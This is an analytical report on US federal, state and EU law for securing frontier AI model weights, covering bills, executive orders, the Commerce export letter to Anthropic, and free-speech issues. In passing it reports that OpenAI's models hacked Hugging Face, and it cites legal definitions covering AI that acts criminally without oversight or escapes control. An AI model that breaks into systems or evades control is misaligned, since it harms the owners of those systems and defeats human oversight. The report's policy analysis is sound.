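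A bipartisan Senate bill would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a playbook on protecting advanced models from theft, sabotage and espionage. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*, the agency would interview experts, visit facilities and review industry frameworks, then send two reports to the congressional intelligence committees, each with a public version. PYMNTS reports that the playbook would cover protection of model weights, insider threats, network access control and counterintelligence.

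A playbook would only offer advice, but it could give companies expertise they lack. RAND thought they would probably need government help to reach SL5, and the NSA knows better than any company how a top intelligence service breaks in. A later law could also use its advice as a standard.

But the agency may not be able to publish the best of that advice. The bill allows a classified annex, and Congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation, warns that smaller firms and independent researchers could miss its contents, but also that too much public detail might help attackers. No company would have to follow the playbook, yet the bill had still made no progress in the Senate by June 2026, seven months after Young introduced it.

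### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a much broader law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the cybersecurity of their weights, according to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Federally licensed private auditors would check whether each company complied with its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

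Under the draft, the GAO would also report on how companies protect weights and whether the protections are sufficient. It would study the industry but would not inspect each company and penalize those that fail. The study might still be valuable because the GAO would assess the companies' protections, whereas Banks and Grassley left each company to assess its own.

On 23 July, two days after news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill dropped the cybersecurity chapter that contained the GAO study of weights, but strengthened other parts. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called the original draft the most serious bipartisan effort yet at comprehensive AI legislation.

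The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody is hurt. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must report such an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The June draft and Anthropic's proposal both allowed 15 days. The bill also covers models that have not been deployed, whereas OpenAI's blueprint mentioned only deployed ones. It does not list theft of training data.

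The reporting period starts only when the developer learns enough to suspect a theft, so a company with poor monitoring may never find out about one and never have to report it. Taken alone, this rule gives companies a small incentive not to monitor too closely. The bill relies on its other duties to counter that incentive.

Those duties grow with the size of the company:

- A "large" developer has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It must publish a framework that covers security for its unpublished weights, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
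- A "very large" developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It must also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including requirements for weight security. This is the most important difference from the companies' proposals in June. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company could honestly describe weak security and have no duty to improve it. Under the Act, Commerce could require every framework to protect the weights against, for example, organised criminals and insiders, and a company that fell short could be fined. But the Act would not oblige the department to be that specific, and a vague rule would again leave the companies to set the standard.

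The licensed organisations would judge adequacy against "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts criminally without human oversight, or escapes control. The definition covers a terrorist using a stolen model to make a pathogen, but not a Chinese laboratory using one to build a better model, because losing a lead in AI isn't damage of that kind. The bill therefore addresses the safety reasons for securing weights much better than the national security reasons, and an assessor could reasonably approve defences that would stop a gang but not an intelligence service.

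The bill sensibly lets a company make auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything, so an audit need not create a new way to steal the weights. It is less clear about what the government would see. A company may redact its audit report to protect its cybersecurity. One clause has the company send Commerce the redacted version, but another requires it to give Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. This needs fixing because the redacted pages are likely to be the ones that matter for weight security.

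The maximum fine is also oddly out of proportion to developers' revenue. The smallest "very large" developer takes in $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum for one continuing violation would cost it about a fifth of its daily revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would lose less than 1%. For a developer that takes in just over $50 million over three years, or about $46,000 a day, the same maximum is more than 20 times its daily revenue. Anthropic's idea of fines that rise with revenue would avoid this.

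As with the pledges, a company could still publish its own weights. It would not need permission, but the bill treats publication as a substantial change to the model, so the company would have to publish a report on the model's risks no later than the weights.

### Tests before release, and permission to cooperate

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 18 September with the New York Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills writes for a small AI news site, which is a weak source for the details of a bill. He mentions no duty to protect weights. If his account is right, the bill would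 help the government learn which models are worth stealing, but would not help it assess how well their owners protect them.

Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, has proposed exempting companies from antitrust law when they share information or help each other in good faith to reduce certain AI security risks. The risks listed in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, June 2026) include the copying of weights, large-scale distillation and compromised training datasets. Few other texts in Congress mention the security of training data.

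This is close to what Meserole asked for on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum. Latta went further and would also let rivals agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first told the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Companies that hold back on security for fear of falling behind could then lawfully slow down together. They still couldn't force each other to keep the agreement, which was Amodei's worry at Davos.

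### State laws, auditors and the White House

Much of the disagreement over the June draft concerns provisions that have little to do with weights. For three years, the draft would have overridden state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. LawAI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept such a bill. Trahan has written that the announcement of Mythos helped persuade her. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

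The FRONTIER Act narrows the override to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but those are the main things states have regulated in frontier AI. Supporters want companies to have one set of rules, while opponents fear that Congress will replace working state laws with a weaker federal one. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. A member who supports the weight-security clauses but opposes the override has to vote against both.

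The same coalition wants the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and wants independent audits to be mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these demands, but companies would still write their own frameworks and choose and pay their auditors, which was one of Khan's objections to OpenAI's blueprint. The business groups that preferred voluntary rules in 2025 have the opposite complaint. Another problem is that the licensed organisations don't exist yet. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the very large developers would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a licensed organisation, so even without delays they could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law.

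President Trump has been the largest obstacle to any duty on companies. In August 2026 he said lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business" (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Some Republicans publicly disagree with him. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that Young, who sponsored the playbook bill, was urging the administration to do more and had warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids.

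None of this explains very well why the playbook bill stalled. The bill would not override state law, require audits or cost companies anything, and the White House had told agencies in its own Action Plan to help developers keep out spies. One possible reason is that the NSA can write such advice without a new law, so nobody has to push for the bill. Another is that small bills rarely get floor time on their own, and Congress has enacted some AI security provisions by attaching them to its annual defence legislation.

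### The calendar and the new caucus

The Hugging Face break-in made AI safety urgent in Congress but shifted attention from model theft to models escaping. That week Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a rival to the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* describes lawmakers who wanted mandatory incident reports and tests before release. The September coalition letter does not mention weights.

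Senators then tried to agree on a bill before the November midterm elections. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. As majority leader, Thune largely decides what the Senate votes on. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week.

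Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described the main idea as a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would let someone outside the company check its precautions, and weak protection of a dangerous model could well count as unreasonable. But "reasonable" doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop, so the secretary, and probably the courts, would have to decide.

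Other members pressed their own versions at the same time. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the House, Trahan and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer urged leaders of both parties to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). With so many competing bills, a member could support action on AI without voting for any of them.

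Bills that have not been enacted expire when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027. The 2024 bill expired this way. With so little time left, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it.

Some members are already preparing for the next Congress. On 19 November George Whitesides and Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported that seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans and thought this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. The caucus includes only about 6% of the House and has no formal power to advance a bill. Its members plan to push bipartisan legislation and to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly after security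 incidents. They say they want "targeted" measures that do not endanger innovation. A short bill on weight security would fit that description, but the dangers they named at the launch were catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security, and only the last clearly covers the theft of weights.

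## Presidential orders and export controls on model weights

A president can act on AI security without 60 votes in the Senate. Existing laws let the executive branch demand information from companies and restrict what they send abroad, and both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used those powers on frontier AI. But the president who issues an order can cancel it, and so can the next one. Three of the four main measures since 2023 are gone. The shortest lasted 18 days and the longest less than 15 months.

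### Biden's reports and the 2025 export rule

Biden signed the first of these orders, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require information from industry. Companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government who owned and held the weights, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report how they protected the integrity of the training process, so the order covered tampering as well as theft.

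Unlike the White House pledges of the same year, this rule was compulsory, but it required companies only to describe their security, not to improve it. With reports from every leading developer, officials could still have compared their security and found the weakest, which nobody can do from the companies' published frameworks.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes his campaign promise to repeal the "dangerous" order that "hinders AI Innovation". He was objecting to the whole 36-page order. The reports on weights seem unlikely to have slowed research much.

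A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department also brought model weights under export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that licenses exports, announced the rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). It covered advanced chips and "certain closed artificial intelligence (AI) model weights", but not open-weight models. A company would have needed the Bureau's permission, or an exception in the rule, before sending the controlled weights abroad.

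Export licensing can limit how many places hold a copy of a model's weights, which matters if one of those places is a badly guarded foreign data centre, but it doesn't directly stop thieves, who won't apply for a licence. The rule also revised a programme for approving data centres in advance. Operators had to meet conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and staff in return for easier access to controlled technology. This made security a condition of doing business abroad, but it didn't protect weights that stayed on a company's American servers.

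Companies never had to comply with the control on model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave them until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). A few of the data centre requirements had a 365-day delay (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule.

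Its stated reason was that the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The objection was probably more about chips than weights, since the rule also capped chip exports country by country. Ending the rule also ended its control on weights, and Commerce lost a legal category it could have used a year later.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

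Trump signed his own order on AI security on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners.

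The opening section makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but no later section directs anyone to protect a developer's weights. The clause on early access mentions "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" as conditions on the government's access, which protect companies against careless or disloyal officials.

The order's protection is worth having because the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. But the order does not address careless or disloyal employees at the company.

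Trump went a little further three days later in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The help could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. The 2025 Action Plan had promised something similar. The memorandum also gives a role to the NSA's AI Security Center, which would write the playbook in the stalled Senate bill.

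The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. In the opening lines, Trump gave the general reason that his administration refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Companies had also lobbied. He called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters "I didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

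One of those aspects may have been the length of the review. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes.

The clause against licensing limits only what agencies can do under that one section, and the final section leaves all their existing powers intact. These include Commerce's power to require export licences, which it used ten days later.

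### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a limited group (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to let foreign nationals anywhere use either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer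 Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig describes Lutnick's letter as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

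He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

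Lutnick then lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence because "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He reserved the right to change the list of partners "at any time" (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). On 30 June, after a review of the security concerns, he lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first for trusted organisations, while Fable 5, the public version, remained unavailable. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the model.

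### A control on access

The letter could in principle have restricted three things. The table follows the distinction in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and adds points from the Harvard Law Review essay.

| What the licence covers | Whom it restricts | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Well, because handing over weights probably counts as releasing technology |
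| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who would receive, for example, information needed for a cyberattack | Arguably, if the output is information needed to develop or use something already controlled |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because a user sees only the answers, never the weights or code |

Lutnick chose the broadest of these. He named the two models themselves and barred foreign nationals from using them for any purpose, even though the weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled.

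The law is unsettled on when a foreigner's access to controlled technology counts as an export. Showing the technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is actually released. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

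Distillation gives Commerce a better argument. If a Chinese company can use its access to copy some of a model's abilities, then selling that access releases part of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US as an export. By that reasoning, the possibility of distillation isn't enough to make selling access a release of technology either.

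The order regulated access, and theft was at most a secondary concern. It did not require Anthropic to encrypt anything, reduce the number of staff who could copy the weights, or slow the traffic leaving its servers. A company would have had to obey the same order whether it could stop a foreign intelligence service or barely stop an amateur. Unlike any of the pledges, the licence requirement carried a serious penalty, but it did not enforce any protection of the weights.

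The ban on foreign employees is the partial exception, because it reduced how many insiders could access the models. Like the senators' questions about Chinese staff, it used nationality as a rough proxy for trustworthiness. Rozenshtein adds that the ban might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government, and that a lasting ban would make it much harder for American companies to hire foreign talent.

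The Commerce Department might have had a stronger basis for controls if it had kept the 2025 rule, which would have listed model weights as a separate item of controlled technology. Even then, a control on weights would not have applied to customers who only typed questions into a model.

### Was it a licence in all but name?

Members of Congress objected within a week. On 18 June, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put twelve questions to Lutnick in a letter (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked, among other things, what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether he had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order. The signers were not all allies on AI policy, as Lieu and Obernolte were soon sponsoring rival AI bills.

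Five Democratic senators followed on 3 August, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the security concern might have been real, but warned that even justified interventions do damage when the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They argued that customers who fear losing an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one, and pointed to a Chinese AI laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The worry is reasonable, though a share price is weak evidence of what customers will do.

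The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built a "de facto licensing system", and its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. As far as is publicly known, nobody had sent OpenAI a letter or threatened it with a penalty. But its main rival had just lost its two best models for two weeks, and the Center for American Progress thinks that served as a threat to every developer.

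The secrecy around the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 adds to the suspicion. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and it was still not public in mid-October. It may contain terms on how companies must guard their weights, but outsiders cannot tell.

The administration has defended both its reasons for imposing the controls and the process it followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail in a dangerous way. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that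 no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Sacks has a point about urgency. If a publicly sold model could help foreign intelligence services break into American systems, officials could not spend months on a normal rulemaking. That justifies acting on a Friday evening, but it doesn't explain why the company had received only verbal evidence of the problem, or why the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting at the time, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, which made it easier to see the order as a punishment.

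Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The senators asked for much the same, and so does the think tank, which concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. They mostly object to who decides and by what rules.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

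Any licensing requirement for weights must also comply with the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission before someone may speak. If publishing weights is speech, courts may well strike down the requirement.

The nearest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the State Department used export controls to stop Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion and the government settled, but two other appeals courts treated source code as speech, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The *Corley* court still upheld a ban on distributing the code, which unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

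*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are different because even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers and see what they mean, and people share them so that a machine can run them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that a padlock is not speech even though giving someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works.

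He allows for two exceptions. A limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, and someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation. He thinks the government could still win in the second case if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more than necessary.

Other lawyers disagree. An essay in Lawfare treats language models as models of expressive activity, or "pure speech". Under that view, a law restricting them would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass in American constitutional law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) agree with Rozenshtein about the weights but view limits on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, as a form of prior restraint.

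If they are right, the restriction Lutnick chose has weaker constitutional footing than one on model weights would. Rozenshtein's argument works for weights, which nobody can read. It is much weaker for the questions and answers that the June order cut off, because those are in ordinary language. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the model and its answers are "informational materials".

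The courts may take years to settle this. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for a ruling. One model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. Lutnick's licence requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and he kept the power to rewrite the terms of the exemption. Londono (2026) similarly complains in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that few clear limits apply to the government's power to punish AI companies.

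A duty to guard weights against theft avoids most of these free-speech objections. A company that keeps a model secret isn't trying to publish the weights, so requiring it to encrypt them or limit who can copy them doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The 2025 export rule was fairly safe from such objections for the same reason, since it covered only weights that their owners had chosen not to release.

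## Laws in force that require weight security

Presidents can cancel each other's orders in an afternoon, but a statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that deal with how AI companies guard their weights:

- California has the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
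- New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version in March 2026, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. The new text is the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and it starts on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois has the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Its main duties start in 2028.
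- The EU has Article 55 of its AI Act, which a code of practice explains in detail.

The state laws share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one template. Each requires a company to publish an account of its security and then follow it, but none specifies how secure the weights must be. The EU directly requires companies to protect the weights, but only at an "adequate" level, which the company and the regulator have to work out between them.

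| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What they must protect | Unreleased weights, from copying and alteration | Same | Same | The model and its physical infrastructure |
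| Type of duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Same, "in detail" | Same | Protect the model |
| Standard | The company's own | The company's own | The company's own | "Adequate"; companies that sign the code must name the attackers they plan for |
| Who checks | Attorney general; no audit | An office in the financial regulator; attorney general; no audit | Private auditor every year; attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
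| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 for the framework and audit | Duty August 2025; fines August 2026 |

### The sentence three states share

All three state laws require a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Because it includes modification, this requirement covers tampering, which the White House, Seoul and Paris pledges left out, but it doesn't mention training data.

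A developer with no security practices would be breaking the law because it would have none to describe. Beyond that very low minimum, each developer sets its own standard. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's sponsor, said the bill "codifies" the voluntary commitments companies had already made. That is a fair description of the part about weights, which, like the commitments, covers only unreleased ones. The bill adds fines for companies that break promises in their frameworks, whereas breaking a promise to the White House carried no penalty.

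*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine state bills, codes and company proposals up to June 2026 and found that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights. This slightly overstates what the states require, since they agree only that a company should write down its measures and follow them. The one text with no security measures was Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law, which CSIS found surprising. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal did include weight security.

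California came close to imposing a real duty of protection in 2024. SB 1047, an earlier bill by Wiener, would have required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections before they began training a large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The veto is weak evidence of what Newsom or the industry thought of the security clause, because the bill also contained obligations for companies that supply computing power and a "kill switch", which was among its most controversial parts. But CSIS concludes more generally that the heavier bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

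California legislators softened even SB 53 before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. Legislators added a requirement to hire outside auditors in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York then dropped a similar audit requirement, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state moved closer to California's text.

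### Developers the revenue test leaves out

Developers must publish a framework only if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it also exempts a young laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and little revenue. Such a company could train one of the best models in the world without having to tell the three states how it protects the weights.

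A developer that isn't large would still have to report serious incidents if it were above the computing threshold, since that duty covers every developer above it. But the penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers, so it isn't clear what would happen if a smaller developer didn't report one.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate smaller models, so the AI Act reaches many more companies. However, the Act regulates providers that put models on the EU market. Aschenbrenner feared the theft of frontier models that laboratories keep for their own research. A laboratory whose only frontier model is of this kind might fall outside both systems.

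### What a state can find out

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the passage on weight security is probably the first one a company will want to redact. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to send that version to anyone.

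Redacting companies' security promises is reasonable when the reader is the public, but harder to justify when the reader is the regulator. California's attorney general has to enforce promises that may be redacted, and the law provides for no inspections or audits that would reveal a broken one.

Employees may be the best source of information about violations. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees for reporting violations if those employees are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who secures the weights could well qualify, and could tell the attorney general directly that the company ignores its own access rules. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no such protection, according to CSIS.

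New York has its own advantage in a regulator that can ask for more. The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, and lets it write rules. The office may consider extra reporting requirements, including having companies send it their frameworks, and could perhaps use this power to see the redacted parts. It probably could not set a minimum level of security, because the clause on new requirements covers reporting and publication.

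Of the three, only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read everything without redactions, though the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

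The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The federally licensed organisations in the FRONTIER Act would have to judge that too.

State officials see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and the Illinois law lets officials see the report "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to hold some. Under the current wording, a company that wanted to withhold the full report from officials would have the stronger argument.

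Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, says that the Illinois Act requires covered developers to adopt safeguards for their weights from 1 January 2027, but the Act's text gives 1 January 2028 for both the framework and the first audit. In 2027, large developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency about who owns them and whom to contact, which does not improve security.

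### A theft that nobody has to report

In California, a company is not legally required to tell anyone if a foreign intelligence service copies its best model and the company notices the next day.

SB 53 lists unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. A theft therefore becomes reportable only after someone's use of the stolen copy kills or injures a person. The reporting deadline, 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, starts after that. By then, a warning is of little use to other companies that the same intruders may have attacked.

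The condition comes from the effort to limit reports to events that cause harm. It makes much less sense for theft than for a model that behaves strangely in testing but does no damage, because the damage from theft comes later and the only good time to act is at the start. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the federal draft of June 2026 dropped the condition. The FRONTIER Act also dropped it.

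Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If a summary lists no thefts of model weights, that will be almost no evidence that none took place.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in the state laws shows that the drafters considered theft, because it covers the risk that a developer's "storage" of a model, as well as its use, will contribute to a disaster. This would include poor storage that let a terrorist steal a model and use it to build a weapon. Otherwise the definition is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act, and it likewise doesn't cover a rival state that uses stolen weights to catch up. The state laws also don't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage.

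### Europe requires the protection itself

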